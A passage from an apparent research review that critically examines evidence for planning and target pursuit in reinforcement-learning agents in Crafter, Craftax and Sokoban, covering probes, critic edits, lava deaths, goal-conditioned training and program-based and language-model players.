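3. They trained the probe to predict, from the features alone, which of the 22 achievements the expert unlocked next.
4. They tested the probe on 10,000 other images.

The probe predicted the next achievement correctly 44.9% of the time, but its confidence was usually low, with a median probability of 0.240 for the correct achievement. Moon and colleagues conclude that the features are only weakly related to the next achievement, and that the agent may struggle to find the best actions towards a specific goal.

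The 4.5% accuracy of guessing at random among 22 achievements is too low a baseline, because some achievements are the correct answer far more often than others. One that takes the expert 200 steps to reach is the correct answer for 200 images, while one that takes five steps is correct for only five. If a third of the images came from the search for iron, a probe that always predicted "iron" would score 33%. Moon and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always predicting the most common achievement.

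A fairer comparison would be a second probe that receives the visible cells and the inventory directly. When the player has a new wood pickaxe, no stone, and rock all around, the next achievement is easy to guess. The encoder sees only the current image $o$, so its features $\phi(o)$ can't hold any information about the next achievement $g$ that the image lacks:

$$I(\phi(o); g) \le I(o; g),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training can only make that information easier for a simple probe to use.

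The images also come from the expert's episodes, so the probe predicts what the expert did next, and the PPO agent might have done something else in the same place. Moon and colleagues don't mention taking the test images from separate episodes from the training images. If they drew all the images at random, about 65% of the test images had a training image within two steps, which would make the test easier.

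### Training the network to encode what comes next

These problems matter much less when comparing two agents, because both receive the same images. Moon and colleagues made such a comparison after adding *achievement distillation*, which alternates normal PPO training with an extra phase that trains the encoder on recorded episodes.

The agent never receives the names of the achievements, only a reward when it unlocks one. The method therefore represents an achievement by the change it causes in the features, $\nu = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$, scaled to length one. It also computes a vector $\psi$ from a state and the action taken there, and another vector $\psi'$ from a random moment in the same episode. Training then minimises

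$$-\log \frac{\exp(\psi \cdot \nu / c)}{\exp(\psi \cdot \nu / c) + \exp(\psi' \cdot \nu / c)},$$

where $\nu$ belongs to the achievement that followed the first state and $c$ is a constant. If both vectors match $\nu$ equally well, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It approaches zero as the first becomes much more similar to $\nu$ than the second. The features thus come to indicate which achievement lies ahead.

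A second part of the method pairs similar-looking achievements from different episodes and trains the encoder to represent them similarly, so that its representation of collecting wood is much the same on every map. A third part gives the policy and the critic the features of the latest achievement, as a small memory.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 15.6 |
| With prediction of the next achievement | 19.0 |
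| With matching between episodes as well | 20.4 |
| With the latest achievement as memory as well | 21.8 |

With the full method, the probe's accuracy rose to 73.6% and its median confidence to 0.752. This is not very surprising, because the encoder had trained on nearly the same task that the probe measures. The higher Crafter score is more informative, because it suggests that features indicating what comes next also help the agent act. With the full method, the agent collected iron in just over 3% of episodes, 20 times as often as DreamerV3.

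The vector $\psi$ depends on the action, so an agent could in principle compute it for every possible action and pick the one that leads to the achievement it wants, but this agent uses the networks that produce $\psi$ only during training. During play, the policy turns its features directly into action probabilities. Those features may help a reactive policy just as much as one that pursues targets.

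### What the critic has learned

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Shawheen Naderi, Fatemeh Akherati and Yubei Chen studied the critic instead. They took individual states from the 10,000 test episodes of their memoryless PPO agent, changed only one feature at a time, and compared the critic's predictions. If the critic learned only that diamonds are associated with reward, a visible diamond should raise its prediction whether or not the player can mine it.

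For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues took the state just before the player mined its first diamond in an episode. They made four versions of it by either keeping or removing the iron pickaxe, and either keeping the diamond or replacing it with stone. The critic should predict the most reward when both the pickaxe and the diamond are present. The other tests follow the same pattern. The last column below shows the share that a critic with random predictions would get right.

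| Edit | Expected result | States | Share as expected | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Highest with both | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Highest with both | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripe plant made unripe | Lower when unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Early and late inventories swapped | Late inventory lowers the value in both settings | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
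| Water removed | Matters most at low health and low drink | 9,473 | 82.3% | about 23% |
| Cows removed | Matters most at low health and low food | 9,692 | 83.2% | about 23% |

The diamond test has a gap. A critic that simply added a bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would also predict the most with both, without having learned that one is needed for the other. The quantity that reveals the connection is

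$$[V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) - V(\text{diamond})] - [V(\text{pickaxe}) - V(\text{neither})],$$

which is zero for a critic that only adds bonuses. The paper doesn't report it for diamonds. It is probably positive, though, because more tools in the inventory generally lower the critic's prediction. A pickaxe that lowers the value when there is nothing to mine, and raises it when there is a diamond in front of the player, must count for something in combination with the diamond.

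Tools should lower the critic's prediction because they indicate that the player has already earned some of the available points. The network's input doesn't record which achievements the player has unlocked. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, it contains only the visible cells, 12 inventory entries, four levels for health, food, drink and energy, the direction the player faces, the light, and whether the player is asleep. For a critic without memory, the best clue to how many points remain is what the player carries. A player with an iron pickaxe has almost certainly already earned the points for the earlier tools.

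To test this, Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of two states from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and the other four-fifths of the way through. They take the result to mean that the critic has learned that the game's reward is finite. More precisely, the critic has learned to use the inventory as a clue to how much reward is left, which works in normal episodes. If a player were given a full set of tools at the start, the critic would predict little reward even though every point was still available. That prediction could even be right, because the critic is trained to predict the reward that this particular policy will collect, and the policy may also stop making tools once they are in the inventory.

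In the water test, thirst increased the effect of visible water more consistently than low health did. For a player with low health, visible water added more to the prediction at zero drink than at full drink in 98.5% of states. For a thirsty player, it added more at low health than at full health in 85.6% of states.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the world. The critic has clearly learned which combinations of things come before reward. But every state in the diamond test comes from the last moment before success, and the agent had met many such states in training, so the critic needed only to associate holding an iron pickaxe and facing a diamond with a point on the next step. They note that the test does not cover diamonds further away. A model that an agent could plan with would also have to predict what the world will look like after an action,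 whereas a critic outputs only one number.

PPO would not be a planner even if its critic represented the whole game, because the policy doesn't use the critic when choosing actions and may have learned something different, as in CoinRun. Researchers could study what the policy has learned by feeding it the same edited states and recording how its action probabilities change. Naderi and colleagues report no such test.

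### Why do most episodes end in lava?

Of the 10,000 recorded episodes, 69.0% ended with the player walking into lava. The share was 78.0% in episodes with a diamond and 64.2% in the rest. Naderi and colleagues believe the agent ends these episodes on purpose, because little reward remains and it would probably lose health by playing on.

The rewards do favour an early end. Suppose the player has unlocked everything and has full health. The only reward left is for regaining health, which the player must first lose. A point lost at step $D$ and regained at a later step $U$ is worth

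$$-0.1\,\gamma^{D-1} + 0.1\,\gamma^{U-1} < 0$$

in total, because the discount shrinks the later reward more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point lost now and regained 30 steps later costs 0.026. Starving is much worse. If health falls by one point every 16 steps until the player dies, the total cost, valued at the first loss, is

$$0.1 \sum_{k=0}^{8} 0.99^{16k} \approx 0.51.$$

Walking into lava carries no penalty in Craftax-Classic. A diamond the player was certain to reach in 100 steps would be worth only 0.37, so a hungry player far from food could do better by walking into lava than by searching for the diamond until it starved. The player would often do better still by finding food.

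PPO can teach this without any foresight on the policy's part. When the player steps into lava, the episode ends with no further reward, so the action's result compared with the critic's prediction is

$$0 - V(s) = -V(s).$$

If the critic predicts a loss, meaning $V(s)$ is negative, the step into lava counts as better than expected, so PPO makes it more likely. After enough repetitions, a learned reaction to low supplies and nearby lava is enough to produce the step. The critic predicted a loss just before 71.8% of the lava deaths, which fits this account.

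Accidents could explain some of the deaths too. Lava lies deep in the mountains, where agents go to look for diamonds, and an agent that loses nothing by dying there has little reason to learn to be careful. But food, drink or energy was at two or less before 99.2% of the lava deaths, although 57.2% of the players had full health. Pure accidents should not depend on thirst or hunger. The paper doesn't report how common low supplies and negative predictions are late in the game generally, so it is unclear how strongly these figures count against accidents. An agent that has stopped looking after itself might be low on something most of the time.

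Naderi and colleagues' second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, collected more diamonds, ate more ripe plants and stopped walking into lava in this way. The paper shows the rates in a chart but doesn't give numbers, and there was only one training run with the penalty. The penalty rewards staying alive for its own sake. Dying 100 steps later reduces the discounted penalty from 2 to 0.73, a gain of 1.27, which is more than the reward for a diamond. In that time, saplings ripen and the player comes across more of the map.

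The second agent shows that PPO can learn to avoid lava when touching it is penalized, so the first agent's deaths were within its control. But the penalty would reduce careless accidents as well as learned reactions and deliberate exits. A better test would start from states where the player stands next to lava with low supplies, raise the supplies to full, and check whether the policy becomes less likely to step in. If it did, accidents could not fully explain the deaths. This test would still not distinguish a learned reaction from a deliberate choice, because both would respond to the supplies. The paper calls states with a negative prediction "depressed" and the lava deaths suicide, but a reaction reinforced by training is enough to explain the results.

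Eating ripe plants, at least, doesn't depend on the penalty. After 100 billion steps without it, the first agent ate a ripe plant in 52.8% of logged episodes, compared with about 19% of the 10,000 test episodes at 10 billion steps. The later rates are all multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from 36 episodes, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The rate of collecting diamonds rose only from 35.0% to 41.7%, which could be chance.

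### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

To show that a policy plans, researchers have to find a plan inside it and demonstrate that the policy acts on that plan. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes the usual way to establish that a feature has a causal role, which is to change the network's representation of the feature and see whether the policy behaves as if the world had changed.

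Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this in Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. They require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. Their agent has no separate model of the game. Its network has three layers with memory, each laid out like the board, and runs through them three times before every move.

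The first probes predicted, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. A probe that used only the network's features for that square did far better than a probe given the raw board. The 44.9% result in Crafter lacks such a comparison with raw input. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

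The routes also developed in a way that looks like search, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes changing when a first route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves at the start, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the wait went on, as one would expect if the agent was still improving its plan. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker than the rest because it consists largely of selected examples.

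The decisive experiment changed the plans directly. Bush and colleagues built boards with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each answer $k$, such as "the player will never step here". Adding it to the features $h_{x,y}$ of a square,

$$h_{x,y} \leftarrow h_{x,y} + w_k,$$

should make the network represent that answer. They added "never" along the short route and a direction on one square at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the board by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

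| Layer edited | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits didn't specify the rest of the long route, so the agent had to fill it in. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the routes decoded by the probes changed to match. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar plan representation, which influences the agent's behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), traces the mechanism in more detail. It reports that changing the network's weights let the plan signals travel further across the board without fading, which enabled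 the network to solve a level.

Training without an explicit model can therefore produce planning, but Sokoban encourages it more than Crafter does. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, nothing moves at random, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Crafter, most of the map is out of view, creatures move unpredictably, and a wrong turn usually only wastes time. The Sokoban network is also well suited to planning because its repeated passes can spread information from square to square, much like the distance calculation for finding a way round a lake. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more ordinary network in Sokoban, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

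### Looking for targets in a Craftax agent

The closest equivalent in Craftax is *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), a preliminary study of a PPO agent with about 5 million parameters and a transformer memory. After the agent had trained for 1 billion steps, the researcher trained probes to predict the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather or craft, and the next visible square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation, because the surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious.

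This result casts doubt on how much we can conclude from the 44.9%, although the Crafter encoder had to work from images and the Craftax agent received a list of symbols. If the observation alone is enough to predict the next achievement, an accurate probe doesn't show that the agent has represented a target.

The researcher also tried to steer the agent by adding the probes' vectors to its features, but the agent did not start pursuing other targets. This failure is weaker evidence than success would have been, because the agent could represent targets in a form that a linear probe can't find, or over a longer horizon than "next". Still, the same kind of edit worked well in Sokoban.

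Changing the network's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each copy for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, and discouraging large changes to the weights. When the researcher copied only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights, out of 5 million, back into the original agent, it did about as well at the new task as the fully retrained copy. Weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, and an agent that received the weights for two tasks usually pursued both.

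*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* interprets these weights as "goal-conditioned reflexes", meaning that certain conditions trigger behaviour suited to a particular goal. Retraining on coal would then strengthen the agent's existing reactions that lead to coal. The small number of weights is consistent with this interpretation, but it could also fit an agent that compares outcomes and now values one of them more. Each set of weights came from training on a separate task, and the study found no single place in the network where an arbitrary new goal could be inserted. The researcher finds the results inconclusive on whether the weights evaluate goals, but thinks long-term planning is unlikely.

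### Memory and future positions in ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) provides more favourable evidence from ForageWorld, a modified version of Craftax. The player must survive on a map of up to 96 by 96 cells, with food in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. The agent has memory and is trained with PPO, and its reward depends on keeping health, food, drink and energy above half.

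On held-out maps, the agents first explored in widening loops from their starting point and then travelled directly between food patches they had already found. They preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. An agent can't return to a patch that is out of view by reacting only to the current screen, and agents without memory performed much worse.

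Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that the agents plan ahead. A linear probe on the features in an agent's memory could predict the player's position 50 to 100 steps into the future better than a baseline based on average movement. This worked only if the agent had also been trained to predict its own current position relative to the start. Without that extra training, the probe did no better than chance, so the result doesn't show that PPO's normal training produces such features.

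An agent that only tracks its current position could also pass this test. The player starts in the middle of the map, so a player 40 cells east of the start has at most eight cells left in that direction and will probably be further west in 100 steps. These agents also tend to return to the start. A probe given only the current position would show how much of the prediction comes from these patterns. In a later summary, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that it is very difficult to tell planning from simple rules by behaviour alone, since an agent walking towards food could be following a route or deciding again at every step.

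They didn't alter the predicted positions inside the network to see whether the player would go somewhere else, the step that made the Sokoban result convincing. No published study appears to have done this successfully with a policy trained on Crafter or Craftax. A suitable experiment would use an agent with memory that has passed two diamonds before making its iron pickaxe. Researchers would try to find where the network represents the diamond the agent is heading for, and edit it to represent the other one. If the agent then went to the other diamond by a route it had to work out for itself, it would have passed much the same test as the Sokoban agent.

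## Can agents reach newly specified targets on new maps?

In both Craftax games, agents can reach many assigned targets on maps they have never seen, but in the largest tests they had trained on all of those targets. Two studies from 2026 also tested agents on new combinations of familiar targets, with some success. In both studies, a written program rather than a neural network determined what the agent should do next.

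Assigning a target tests goal pursuit more directly than counting achievements, because the right behaviour can change while the map stays the same. Suppose a player stands between a tree and a lake. In the ordinary game, an agent with a habit of hitting trees and an agent that needs wood for a table both walk to the tree. If the target is water, only the agent with the habit should still walk to the tree. A reactive policy $a_t = f(o_t)$ receives only the observation, so it can't behave differently for different targets.

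A *goal-conditioned agent* receives the target $g$ as well. It could still work by reflex, though, with

$$a_t = f(o_t, g),$$

which amounts to a separate set of reactions for each target. Training can build up many such sets in the same way that it builds up one. It therefore matters a great deal whether the agent has practised the target before.

### CraftaxGC

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) turns Craftax into a test of this kind, called CraftaxGC. Its targets are conditions that a program can check from a single observation, such as carrying exactly five wood, having a furnace directly to the right, owning an iron sword or being on a certain floor. There are 136 targets in Craftax-Classic and 512 in full Craftax. Every episode has a new map, and an agent that reaches its target during training gets another target on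 the same map and continues from where it is.

The agent earns a reward only for reaching the target it currently has, and most attempts fail. But a failed attempt can still be informative about other targets. An agent on its way to some iron may pass a lake and pick up coal. To use this information, the training method, LEO (for "Learning Everything all at Once"), has a network that outputs a value for every action under every target. Each step of play updates all of them by reducing

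$$\sum_{g} \Big( r_g + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s', a') - Q_g(s, a) \Big)^2,$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is the predicted discounted reward for action $a$ if the target were $g$, and $r_g$ is the reward that this step would have earned under that target. Learning about all 512 targets this way slows training by only 34% compared with learning about one. Reprocessing every step separately for each target would be 264 times slower than LEO.

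During play, LEO's network has to compute values for all 512 targets although the agent needs only one, and on easy targets it often does worse than simpler methods. *Dual LEO* therefore adds a second network that takes the target as an input. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with 30% of the weight on LEO. Matthews and colleagues give the example of carrying one coal. The second kind of network never learned this when trained alone. In Dual LEO, the LEO network learned to do it early but badly, which gave the second network enough successful examples to become good at it.

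The table gives success rates for this version of Dual LEO after 1 billion steps. Ranges cover the four directions in which the object can lie.

| Target | Craftax-Classic | Full Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Carry nine wood | 98% | 90% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 91% | 87% |
| Carry one coal | 98% | 57% |
| Stand next to iron | 95–96% | 22–24% |
| Carry one iron | 0% | 1% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% |
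| Stand next to a diamond | 34–36% | 1–2% |
| Stand next to a ripe plant | 0% | 0% |
| Reach the first dungeon | | 20% |
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | | 0% |

In Craftax-Classic, the average over all 136 targets works out at about 75%, and 28 targets have a rate of zero. In full Craftax, the rates for more than 300 of the 512 targets round to zero. Many of those are very remote, such as carrying 95 pieces of iron or standing next to the final boss. (Another version of Dual LEO, built on PPO, had a higher average in both games and a much higher one in full Craftax. Matthews and colleagues show its results for individual targets only as curves.)

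In Craftax-Classic, the goal-conditioned agent can make a stone pickaxe 91% of the time and walk up to iron 95% of the time. If it did one after the other, and the two were independent, it would collect iron in about 86% of episodes, but it almost never does. Ordinary PPO agents get far beyond this point in the same number of steps, but they are rewarded for every stage along the way, while a goal-conditioned agent sent for iron is rewarded only once it has the iron. An agent that has rarely or never mined iron has had little chance to learn that it needs the pickaxe, so the failure doesn't prove that it can't pursue targets. It does show that an agent can learn two skills without learning to combine them.

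The torch results are more favourable. The game seems to make torches four at a time, since the agent reached a target of four in 41% of attempts and five in only 5%. Yet it reached three in 40%. To do that, it would normally have to make four and place one, which would be strange without that target. Arrows seem to come in pairs, and the agent reached two in 81% of attempts but one or three in only 1%. It can only get rid of an arrow by shooting it, and the bow is in the dungeon. The torch results show that the target clearly affects what the agent does with the same materials. But a reaction such as "with four torches and a target of three, place a torch" would be enough to produce them, and the agent had practised exactly this.

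CraftaxGC tests agents on new maps, but all its test targets appear in the training list. Matthews and colleagues drew each training target at random from those the agent had already met, even by accident, and then measured success on the same list. LEO also couldn't accept a new target, because its network has one set of outputs per target.

### Targets described in words

An agent that receives its target as text could at least be given a new one. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* trained such an agent on 256 targets in full Craftax. A language model turned each target's description into a list of numbers, which the agent received with every observation. The test again used the training targets, so it doesn't show how the agent would respond to an unfamiliar description.

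The study mainly examines how to choose which target to practise next. Averaged equally over all 256 targets, the best agent's success rate was 31.3%, and it reached 41.3% of the targets at least occasionally. This agent could also use what it had learned for one target as a temporary subroutine while working on another.

A second experiment tested four targets: entering the dungeon, defeating a skeleton, carrying 64 wood and placing a furnace. Agents that practised only the target they would be tested on had a success rate of zero on all four after about 1.5 billion steps. Agents that also practised other targets, chosen partly with a language model's help, placed a furnace in 79% of attempts and entered the dungeon in 44%. Agents evidently learn distant targets by first learning nearer ones. That makes it harder to find out what they would do with a target if they had not trained on nearer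 ones that lead to it.

### Skills with prerequisites

Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, put the stepping stones into a program. A language model reads the game's source code and invents skills for the agent to learn. It writes each one as a short program with a condition for success and a list of requirements, and each requirement names an earlier skill that can fulfil it. For a stone pickaxe, the program runs through these checks:

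1. If the player has no wood, the active skill is "mine wood".
2. If the player has no stone, it is "mine stone", which has requirements of its own, such as a wood pickaxe.
3. If no table is near, it is "place a table".
4. If everything is in order, it is "make a stone pickaxe".

The program repeats the checks at every step, so if the player uses up its wood on the way, the program sends it back for more. The policy, a network trained with PPO, receives only the name of the active skill and earns a reward for completing it.

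Bornemann and colleagues tested this in Craftax-Classic with its standard settings, which means a new map for every episode. They had removed all mention of the 22 achievements from the material that the language model read. After 100 million steps, the agent's average success rate over the 22 achievements was 67.2%, compared with about 39% for each of two earlier methods in which a language model invents the targets. It made an iron pickaxe in 94.7% of episodes and collected a diamond in 16.0%. It never placed a stone or woke up from sleep on request, probably because no suitable skill existed for these. (For each achievement, the researchers assigned the agent the invented skill with the most similar name.)

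They then took the same trained network and replaced the repeated checks with a fixed list of steps for each skill.

| | Requirements checked at every step | Fixed list of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Collect stone | 99.8% | 20.0% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Average of 22 achievements | 67.2% | 44.2% |

The loss of flexibility explains only part of the difference, because the language model also made more mistakes when it had to write out whole lists. Still, the network was the same in both columns. Much of what looks like target pursuit in this agent, such as detecting that something is missing and going to get it, happens in the program. For example, the network only has to be able to mine stone when the program specifies stone.

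In a longer experiment in full Craftax, the language model invented about 90 skills. The agent then faced four tasks it hadn't trained on, each with up to 11 stages. One required making tools and torches, defeating eight orcs, descending to the Gnomish Mines and eventually getting a diamond. For each task, a language model wrote a program that called the learned skills in turn. The agent averaged 50.5 on a geometric scale like Crafter's. An agent that had trained on Craftax's own rewards and then practised each task scored 47.9, and one that had practised each task without that earlier training scored 12.2. So the agent did about as well on new combinations of its skills as the better of the two agents that had practised the tasks. But Bornemann and colleagues kept every player's health above a minimum so that episodes wouldn't end early, and the scores would presumably be lower in the normal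 game.

### From 0.29% to 50.49%

Gallego's coding agents wrote a program that plays Craftax without a neural network and keeps its persistent goals in a stack. When the player leaves the ice floor to find food, the program puts the food trip on top of the stack and keeps the goal of exploring the ice floor beneath it until the trip succeeds or the program abandons it.

The coding agents improved this program over many rounds, and Gallego changed what they learned from each test. He then ran 25 saved versions on the same 2,048 maps, which the coding agents had not used.

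| What the coding agents worked from | Episodes reaching the last floor, at the end of the stage |
|---|---|
| Results of whole episodes | 0.29% |
| The pass rate for each floor | 10.45% |
| Play continued from saved positions | 15.09% |
| The same, with separate work on each persistent goal | 30.18% |
| Further work on predictions and on parts of the program used across floors | 50.49% |

Whole-episode results stopped being useful because almost no episode got far enough to test the code for the deeper floors. Pass rates for single floors gave the coding agents a score to improve on every floor, but a change can raise a floor's pass rate and still leave the players who reach the next floor too weak to go on.

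Continued play corrects for this. The coding agents saved the game at some point, such as the start of a trip for food, and let the old and the new version of the program each play on to the end of the episode. What counted was whether the player reached the last floor. Apart from cases where it gets there during the trip itself, the value of a way $u$ of making the trip is

$$Q(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}} \, H(s')\big],$$

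where $s'$ is the situation in which the trip leaves the player, including its supplies and remaining time, and $H(s')$ is the chance of reaching the last floor from there. Success at finding food counts only through its effect on $H$.

The two kinds of feedback often conflicted. In one round, Gallego compared 15 changes by their effect on reaching the next milestone and on reaching the last floor. The rank correlation was −0.71, so changes that were better for reaching the next milestone tended to be worse for reaching the last floor. One change made players 1.85 percentage points less likely to reach floor 3 (the top floor is floor 0), but 4.33 points more likely to reach the last. A new planner halved the time that players spent without water, but lowered arrivals at the last floor by 2.34 points because it sent players past guarded water.

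Gallego ran three control experiments, with one search each. In the first, a coding agent started from the 0.29% version and chose its own feedback. It came up with pass rates for each floor but reached only 1.46%, compared with 4.74% for the corresponding round of the main series. In the second, a coding agent worked without the framework of persistent goals and reached 21.78%, compared with 28.08% with it. The third started with no program and used the most advanced feedback from the beginning. It ended at 0% because no player reached the last floor, so every continuation scored zero. PPO agents face a similar problem when they almost never reach the mines.

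Further work on only the final fight raised victories from 8.94% to 28.37% of all episodes, although the player reached that fight on the same 1,034 maps as before.

### New task sequences without new training

All this work went into reaching a single target, the last floor. To reuse it, coding agents split the program into general abilities, such as mapping, prediction, navigation and crafting, and the list of 149 rules that determine how those abilities are used. Gallego checked that the split version chose the same action as the original at each of 15.6 million decisions.

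Coding agents then wrote a *goal compiler*, a program that turns a task description into a new list of rules without calling a language model. A task has two to eight stages, and each stage requires the player either to reach a floor or to hold certain amounts of wood, stone, coal or iron. Some stages also set a reserve that the player must keep from then on. In one test task, the player must reach floor 1, return to the surface, collect six coal, and go to floor 2 while keeping at least two coal. A player with the old program's priorities would have no reason to return to the surface.

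Five coding agents independently developed a compiler each, using 16 practice tasks of two to four stages. Gallego used eight more tasks of the same lengths to choose among each agent's three attempts. The final test had 48 new tasks, each run on 32 new maps, and two-thirds of the tasks had more stages than any earlier one. For comparison, he also ran the old rules, adding only a block on spending the reserves.

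| Stages in the task | Compiled rules | Old rules with reserves protected |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 74.9% | 57.0% |
| 5–6 | 71.8% | 34.2% |
| 7–8 | 67.2% | 17.4% |
| All 48 tasks | 71.3% | 36.2% |

The old rules complete some tasks by accident, since a player on its way down passes several floors and gathers materials anyway, but this becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Success with the compiled rules falls only from 74.9% on tasks with about three stages to 67.2% on tasks with seven or eight. If each stage carried the same independent risk of failure, the rate for the longer tasks would be roughly 49%. The smaller drop suggests that failures depend more on the map or on particular difficult demands than on the number of stages.

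Knowing the next stage isn't enough. A simple hand-written controller that travelled to the required floor or gathered the required materials completed only 36.9% of the tasks. Reserves often interfered with crafting, and the compiled rules dealt with this by adjusting how much the player collected and which way it went. For 12 of the tasks, Gallego had a coding agent develop separate rules for each task. Those rules succeeded in 65.6% of episodes, while the compilers, which had not seen these tasks, succeeded in 69.5%.

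This is the clearest case of an agent in Craftax reaching targets it was not developed for, but it is a limited one. Although the order and amounts were new, every task was built from a small language of known parts, and none went below floor 3. The coding agents could read the game's source code, and a person decided which kind of feedback they got and when. The results show what explicit target pursuit can do in this game, but they aren't evidence that training on rewards produces it.

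### Language models as players

A language model can also play the game directly by reading a description of the screen and choosing each action. It can accept any target in words without special training, but most tests only count the usual 22 achievements.

Newer models appear to do better than the first ones tested. In early figures from BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, GPT-4o led with 33.1% of Crafter's achievements, or about seven per episode. When the models also received images, GPT-4o's score fell to 26.8% and the largest Llama model's fell from 31.7% to 10.0%, so recognising the scene was part of the difficulty. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova et al., 2026) gives a reference score of 12 achievements per episode for Qwen3.8-27B, which plays from text. The two tests use different setups, so the change of model may not account for the whole increase.

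GPT-5.4 mini did less well in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, unlocking fewer than 30% of the achievements on the held-out maps within 2,000 actions. This was true of every method tried, including a library of code built up during play. The same kind of library brought the model close to a perfect score in BabyAI, a simpler grid game with instructions such as picking up one object and then going to another.

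The only direct evidence here on assigned targets comes from Bornemann and colleagues, who also gave their four Craftax tasks to a language model that reasoned in writing before each action. It played each task nine times. In the crafting task, it made a wood pickaxe every time, a stone pickaxe eight times, an iron pickaxe three times and an iron sword once, but never iron armour. Its average score over the four tasks was 6.7, compared with 50.5 for Bornemann and colleagues' own agent. They attributed the model's failures to poor exploration. Not knowing the recipes doesn't explain the failures, because the model had the game's source code.

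### What knowledge of Minecraft changes

Crafter imitates Minecraft, and language models are trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. They therefore start with information that a PPO agent has to discover by trial and error, such as that a table is made from wood, that making a pickaxe requires a table and that mining diamonds requires iron. Crafter's code has been public since 2021, so their training data may even include the exact recipes. Their scores are therefore little evidence of how fast an agent can learn the game, and comparing them with the scores of agents trained for 1 million steps doesn't show which learning method is better.

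A network can learn some of this knowledge from recorded play alone. Sorokin and colleagues trained language models with 5 to 50 million parameters from scratch on recorded play by Qwen3.8-27B. After imitation alone, the models scored between 8.6 and 8.7, regardless of size. After further training with PPO, a model with 5 million parameters scored 14.3, more than Qwen3.8-27B, although this score comes from training episodes, not a separate test.

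Prior knowledge is less of a problem for the question of target pursuit. An agent that chooses actions for their effects has to know those effects, and it can have learned them from books. But the usual order of play is also in the books, so a model that goes from wood to table to pickaxe may be predicting what each step makes possible, or it may be following a familiar script. These look the same on the standard achievements. They can be told apart when the usual order fails, as it did for GPT-4 in the altered worlds of *Mars*, or when the target requires an unusual order. Gallego's 48 task sequences would be a good test because they include orders that Minecraft guides don't recommend, such as climbing back to the surface for six coal and then keeping two of them on the way down. He tried them only on programs, not on language models playing directly.
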